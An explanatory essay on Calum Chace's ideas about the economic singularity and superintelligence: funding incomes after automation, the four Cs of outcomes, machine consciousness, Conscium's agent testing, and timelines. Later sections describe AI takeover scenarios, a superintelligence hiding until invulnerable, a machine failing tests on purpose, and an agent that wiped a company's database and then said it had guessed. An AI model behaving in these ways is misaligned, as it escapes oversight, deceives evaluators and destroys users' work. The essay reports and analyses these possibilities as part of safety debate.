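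The Covid payments show that governments can get money to people quickly, but they could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the cost of supporting people after an economic singularity. Output fell during Covid, whereas machines would be producing more than ever. But governments could also borrow during Covid because they expected people to return to work soon and pay taxes, and after an economic singularity people would not return to work.

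Chace's 2025 column considers only nationalising the machines or taxing their private owners. He prefers taxation because, he says, nationalisation tends to produce badly run economies and would give a few governments control of assets that ought to belong to a global body. A third option is to spread ownership more widely. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) examines ways to raise individuals' income from capital so that workers share in the returns to AI. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also includes capital ownership among the policies it analyses for the United States. Shares would address Chace's 2015 fear more directly than a UBI would, because people would own part of the machines and would not depend on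 a new vote for every payment. But unless the state gave shares away, people would have to buy them while they still had wages to save.

### Do the owners need customers?

Chace has also argued that owners would have to share for their own good. In the 2016 book he wrote that as unemployment spread, demand would fall faster than automation could cut prices, and that economic contraction was "pretty much inevitable". Hanson replied that an economy can do fine if average demand is growing, even when median demand falls.

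Suppose 100 people earn 50 each, a total of 5,000. Machines then cut the incomes of 90 people to 10 each, while the incomes of the ten who own the machines rise to 500 each. The median income falls from 50 to 10, but the total rises to 5,900. As long as the owners spend or invest their money, there is more demand than before. Supermarkets would shrink, while yacht builders and data centres would grow. Hanson called this outcome ethically lamentable and said the political system might have problems.

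Hanson refutes the claim that contraction is inevitable, but a crash is still possible. Owners might hoard cash for a while, and companies selling to ordinary households could go bankrupt before anyone had built the yards and data centres to replace them. The faster jobs disappeared, the worse this would be, and Chace now expects them to disappear very fast.

In his 2025 column, Chace puts the argument in terms of the owners' interests. If they retreated to fortified islands and waited for everyone else to starve, he says, their machines would be useless because they would have no customers. This does not follow, because people sell things in order to buy other things, and an owner whose machines can make everything has no need to sell. If the state taxes an owner $100 and gives it to people who spend it on the owner's products, the owner gets the $100 back but has given away the products.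 Mass markets do help owners by spreading fixed costs, such as the cost of developing a drug, but this would matter less if AI made research cheap.

Owners might also sell to AIs instead of people. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, describes a future in which AI agents do both the work and the buying, and companies compete for the agents' business. In that future, a small elite lives in luxury with a few human servants, and all other humans are unneeded as workers or shoppers.

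Owners would still have reasons to share, such as conscience, fear of revolt and the power of the state. None of these relies on trade, so the outcome would depend on politics, above all on whether governments still answer to voters.

### One possible 2034

The discussion paper tells a story in which politics works. In 2033 most people earn their living by supervising AI agents, which improve so quickly that a typical job description has changed four times in a year. Then Anthropic, Google and Mistral release agents with as much common sense as an adult, called HALs, short for Human-level Agentic Labour. OpenAI, Baidu and others follow within days. The first firms to deploy HALs dismiss almost all their staff and gain a huge cost advantage, so their rivals must copy them or go bust. Within months, HALs have replaced people in most jobs at most companies in rich countries.

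Some countries ban HALs but become uncompetitive, and almost all of them lift the ban within a year. Two countries nationalise their AI companies. Others regulate them more intrusively than any capitalist government ever has, with much the same results. One owner fights back with lawsuits and a political campaign, but has almost no unpaid supporters. There are occasional riots, but most people wait anxiously. In 2034 two owners hand their companies over to their governments and become folk heroes. The cost of a good standard of living falls towards zero, although governments keep prices in place to prevent waste.

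The bans would plausibly fail for exporters, because they have to compete with foreign companies. This reasoning is less convincing for hairdressers, schools and care homes, which face few foreign rivals, so a country could protect some of those jobs if it accepted the cost. The prediction that the defiant owner would be defeated depends on the assumption that governments would keep control of companies earning a large share of the world's income.

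The paper says the least about how people get their money. In its story, countries try different methods and some work, but it doesn't describe any of them. It does say that AI companies must share their gains, that payments should reflect different needs, and that prices should survive. It leaves open who would decide what each person gets, how large a part AI should play in those decisions, and how to prevent corruption. It also says that more central planning seems inevitable. In the story, people who resist central planning support fully automated luxury capitalism, which Chace was recommending in 2025.

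Payments between countries would be harder still. Most of the profits would arise in the few countries with large AI companies, but people everywhere would lose their jobs. Chace wrote in 2025 of taxing oligarchs enough to give everyone on the planet a generous income. Yet even $18,000 a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $148 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. A smaller sum would go further in poor countries, where living costs are lower. Rich countries would have to send abroad far more than they have ever given in aid. The paper raises the question of whether that is politically feasible but proposes no mechanism.

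Countries without such companies also have a timing problem. An article in PoliticsHome argues that the British government cannot realistically make major spending changes before AI's larger effects arrive, but that it may be too late if the government waits for them. According to the article, Britain's real challenge is to capture some of the windfall, for instance by attracting AI firms. Chace has kept looking for answers on London Futurists, the podcast he presents with David Wood. Their guests in 2026 included Oliver Ritchie, a former Treasury official who has written about whether states can afford to support workers displaced by AI.

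### Money first, then meaning

Chace thinks people worry too much about how they would find meaning without jobs. As evidence, he cites Gallup's surveys of how engaged people are at work. His 2025 column says that only 20% of workers worldwide found meaningful connection in their jobs in 2024, while the 2026 paper says that around 15% are engaged and that the result hardly varies across time and place. In the story of 2033, the question of meaning gives way to the more urgent one of what everyone will live on.

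Gallup's global figure for 2024 was 21%, and the 15% figure comes from its 2017 report. The 2024 figure ranged from 13% in Europe to 31% in the United States and Canada. More importantly, Gallup measures how involved and enthusiastic people are at work. Someone can be bored by a job and still depend on it for company, routine and self-respect, so the surveys do not show that four workers in five would lose only their pay.

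Chace's better evidence is that aristocrats, comfortable pensioners and children live well without jobs. Someone or something provides for all of them, which supports his view that income is the harder problem. They also have a recognised place in society, which people who lose their jobs today often lack. Lacking one might matter less if almost everyone were out of work, because nobody would stand out. Chace accepts that some people would struggle with boredom, drink or drugs, and expects society to need new ways to support them.

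The legal scholar Eric Posner is much less hopeful, arguing in Project Syndicate's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* that no policy could protect people from the alienation that sudden, widespread job loss would cause. Pensioners usually know for years when they will stop work, and most of their friends stop at about the same age. The workers in Chace's story have a year or so of warning, and many are still in their twenties.

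## What does Chace say about superintelligence, and would it arrive separately?

Chace's plans for a world without jobs assume that people will still be running it, but they would lose that control in his second singularity, the arrival of superintelligence. In *Machine consciousness*, an undated essay for a New York think tank, he calls this the most significant event in human history because people would no longer control their future. We decide what happens to chimpanzees, though they are genetically close to us, because we are more intelligent, and he expects superintelligent machines to decide what happens to us.

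### The argument of *Surviving AI*

The 2015 book covers whether people can build an AGI, when, and whether it would be safe. According to a reader's notes on the book, published on sive.rs as *Surviving AI*, the answer to the first question is "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". Evolution produced human brains even though it is inefficient, so engineers should be able to produce something as capable. They need not copy the brain, since aircraft designers succeeded without copying birds.

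In November 2015, Chace described to Roell two routes to superintelligence. Researchers could keep improving the AI they had, which had become much better at recognising images and translating speech once it had billions of examples to learn from. Or they could cut a brain into very thin slices, map its neurons and connections, and rebuild it inside a computer. He conceded that the second route was harder than people had thought, because each of the 85 billion neurons is a small computer. Progress since then has come almost entirely by the first route.

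The next step is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, which would design better ones still. Chace expects this transition from AGI to superintelligence to be fast. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, calls a fast transition a hard takeoff and contrasts it with a slow, incremental one that produces fairly stable machines.

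The book also says a copied brain could run two million times faster than the original, because signals travel at about 100 metres a second in neurons and 200 million metres a second in computers. But signal speed alone doesn't determine how fast a brain thinks. A computer may need a great many calculations to imitate one neuron firing, so a copied brain could easily run slower than a real one.

Chace told Roell that the result of superintelligence would probably be either very, very good or very, very bad. A friendly superintelligence could end poverty and ageing. But people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and a machine able to remake the planet might change the air or use up materials they need. Ten years later, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, he imagined an outcome in between, in which a superintelligence goes off to explore the universe and leaves people alone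 on Earth. He thought this would be all right for us but rather demoralising.

### Harm without hatred

Chace stressed to Roell that a machine could be dangerous without disliking people. He used Bostrom's deliberately absurd example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which notices that human bodies contain usable atoms. Giving the machine a kinder goal is hard because people disagree about what wellbeing is, and most of us want things that contradict each other. A machine told to improve human wellbeing might therefore freeze, change its goal or do something perverse. If told to make everyone happy, it might strap us into coffins, feed us through tubes and stimulate the pleasure centres of our brains for ever.

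He also worried that a superintelligence might decide it knew better than people and replace the goals they had given it. This is hard to reconcile with the paperclip example, where the harm comes from a machine that never questions its goal. Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent would normally protect its goals, because changing a goal would leave the present one unfulfilled. If Bostrom is right, the first version of the goal matters enormously, but Chace's concern implies that even a perfect first version might not last.

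Most of these ideas came from other people, as Chace readily said. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised the book as a summary of the key positions in an endorsement on Chace's *Surviving AI synopsis* page. Chace's own contribution in 2015 was mainly to discuss the danger of superintelligence alongside the loss of jobs, and to explain both to people who would not read Bostrom.

### From Friendly AI to the four Cs

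In 2015 Chace thought the outcome was largely up to us. He put his hopes in Friendly AI, the project of designing machines with reliably benevolent goals, which Yudkowsky had set out earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Chace thought the project was very difficult but believed there was plenty of time.

The book rejects the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm. To obey them, a robot would have to work out the consequences of every action into the indefinite future, so it would never finish calculating. Fixed laws would also tie everyone to the morality of the twenty-first century. The book also discusses a proposal, favoured by Elon Musk, that people enhance their own minds with AI, or partly merge with it, so that machines never get far ahead. This would work only if enhancing a brain were about as quick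 as improving a computer.

Chace sorted the possible outcomes of superintelligence into four Cs, which he and David Wood debated in London Futurists' *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (2023).

| | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | Cease: nobody builds superintelligence | Control: people constrain it or align it with their wishes |
| Machines decide | Catastrophe | Celebration, or Consent: it chooses to help |

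Chace counts Cease as bad only because people would miss out on the benefits. In 2023 the two hosts thought it more credible than it had been a few years earlier, perhaps as a fallback plan. In July 2025 he told the Future of Life Institute's host, Gus Docker, that both Cease and Control were impossible. He said no government or company can risk letting a rival have better AI, and only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might change that. Governments could perhaps police the largest data centres for four or five years, but then AI development would become too cheap and too easy to hide. Docker answered that building AI is a choice, and that countries have coordinated on nuclear weapons and some emissions. Chace accepted that stopping was logically possible and in our interest, but he didn't expect it to happen.

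Chace argues against Control because people would have to keep control of something vastly cleverer than themselves forever. But Control might be a bad outcome even if it worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI, and the table has no category for it.

The outcome would then be up to the machines. Chace thinks Celebration is quite likely, because a sensible superintelligence would make itself invulnerable before revealing itself, so it would have no reason to fear us, and it would have the whole universe to use. This answers the worry that a machine would attack people out of fear, but it is much weaker against the paperclip problem, because a machine that wants materials could kill us without any motive to harm us, and it would find the nearest materials on Earth.

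### Would a conscious machine be kinder?

Until recently Chace thought people could do nothing to shift the odds between Catastrophe and Celebration. He now thinks that consciousness, which he calls the fifth C, might shift them. A conscious superintelligence would know from experience what suffering and joy are, so it would be more likely to see our lives as worth preserving. He credits the AI researcher Joscha Bach with the idea and admits that it might fail.

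A being can know what pain feels like without caring about the pain of others. People, for example, are conscious but have not been reliably kind to chimpanzees. In *Machine consciousness*, Chace observes that we respect animals roughly according to how conscious they seem. Few people mind when a builder destroys an anthill, but most would mind if the builder killed cats. A machine a million times cleverer than us might regard us as we regard ants.

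Mindplex's *Conscious AI* warns that consciousness could make a superintelligence more dangerous, because it might feel pain and panic on an astronomical scale and attack people in desperation. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* argues that superintelligence will probably work without consciousness, as a robot arm works without blood. Its argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on whether machines become conscious.

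Chace's interest in the question led to Conscium, which he co-founded in 2024 with Daniel Hulme, its chief executive, and three others. Hulme had sold an AI consultancy to the advertising group WPP and asked friends what he should do next. Chace told him that making superintelligence safe was the most important problem but probably couldn't be solved, and suggested working on the economic singularity instead. Hulme chose superintelligence because he had a hunch that consciousness had something to do with it. The company describes itself as the first "applied AI consciousness research organisation" in London Futurists' *Introducing Conscium, with Daniel Hulme and Ted Lappas*.

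In February 2025 Conscium published an open letter warning that conscious AI systems could suffer if developers were careless. The signatories included the actor Stephen Fry and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In March the Conscium team launched the non-profit Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, or PRISM, whose podcast Chace co-hosts. Chace fears that people may believe an unconscious machine is conscious and neglect their human friends for it, or make the opposite mistake of failing to notice a conscious one and enslave, torture and kill it. Bostrom calls the latter mistake "mind crime".

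If conscious machines are safer for us, that is a reason to build them, but building them creates beings that can suffer. Chace wants a public debate first, and thinks a majority should probably agree before anyone goes ahead. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so for now he would rely on long conversations between the machine and expert judges, although a machine can learn to talk like a conscious being from human writing.

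Conscium's first commercial business tests AI agents, which are programs that can act in the world by, for example, booking a flight. At the simplest level, the agent answers questions to show what it knows. The next level checks whether it can find and use the right tools. At the third, the agent does a whole job in a simulation, such as managing the launch of a new drink at an imaginary marketing agency, and the client gets a report on where it failed. Such tests could catch faults like the one Chace discussed on Future Around & Find Out's *It would be humanity's biggest ever unforced error*, where an agent wiped a company's database and said it had guessed.

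Testing an agent's behaviour would be much weaker protection against a superintelligence that knew it was being tested. As Chace says, a machine clever enough to pass the Turing test is clever enough to fail it on purpose. A mathematical proof of safety would be stronger protection, and he thinks engineers may manage one for an agent running a nuclear power station, but not for everything an economy relies on.

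### Thorstad's objection

All this may matter much less if there is no intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth afterwards that leaves people as far behind machines as mice are behind us. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. World population also grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a famous model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth then slowed.

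Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

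The best reply is that AIs would also do the research. Suppose they do all AI research, and the amount they do doubles whenever their ability doubles. The first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The second then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and the infinite series adds up to only 48 months. Progress accelerates even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling needed three times as much research as the one before, the intervals would be 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down.

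Thorstad's example of chips is on the fast side of that line. Doubling every two years gives about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. But the result for chips may not hold for intelligence, and the reply also assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. They may not if they have to wait for the same computers for their experiments.

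AI doing a growing share of the research would not be enough to prove the reply right. That work would also have to speed up AI progress, and keep doing so as ideas got harder to find. Progress could accelerate at first and then stop accelerating, as world population growth did.

### Chace's dates for AGI

In his first article on AI, in 1980, Chace wrongly predicted that machines would take over work within a few years. In 2015 he was more cautious, telling Roell that AGI was possible in "somewhere between 4 and 8 decades", or between 2055 and 2095. He thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was too optimistic.

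By June 2023 he and Wood were discussing how much earlier people had come to expect superintelligence. Chace does not seem to have named a year for AGI since then, but his other statements imply one. In July 2025 he guessed that the gap between the singularities could be anything from "five minutes" to "10 years". He dated the end of jobs to 2040, which would put superintelligence between 2040 and 2050. His 2026 paper leans towards the 2030s for jobs, which would make superintelligence earlier too. The dates have moved by decades in about ten years, mostly because AI improved faster than he expected.

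### Which singularity would come first?

Since 2015, Chace has expected the economic singularity to come before superintelligence. In his 2025 column, he argues that people are social and emotional animals as well as workers, so a machine could do everything we do for money and still lack some human abilities.

Even if that is true, an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is good at AI research, not one with every human ability. AI research is a paid job, so machines would have overtaken human AI researchers by the economic singularity at the latest, and probably earlier.

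Most of the obstacles that could separate the two events would delay the end of paid work. Automating plumbing and nursing requires capable robots, while automating AI research mostly requires computers. Human inertia may slow automation elsewhere, but AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own work quickly. A machine that replaces a cleaner has to cost less than the cleaner, but a laboratory might pay $1,000 an hour for one that outperformed its best scientists.

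Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects such a delay. Lockwood quotes him as saying in 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably arrive in much less than five years, and that it might take another one to five years to spread through office work. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, included in a forecast list by jdinkla, the median date was 2047 for human-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that can do every task can also do every job, so much of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which makes the survey less useful here.

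Chace's order could still hold in two ways. Shortages of chips and electricity, along with increasingly difficult research, might keep machines near human level for years while they spread through the economy. Or machines might gain advanced kinds of volition and the ability to develop goals, which he mentioned to Docker, only after their other abilities. Until then, they could do our jobs on instruction and never try to take over. This second possibility is a better argument for a gap than the one in his column, but companies already want agents that pursue goals with little supervision.

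Chace admits that he goes "round in circles" about which singularity will come first, and that superintelligence might arrive at the same time as the economic singularity or even before it. If it came first, most people might still have jobs when it arrived. Governments would not have had years of full automation to learn how to share the proceeds, and if Chace is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, the machine would decide how to share them.
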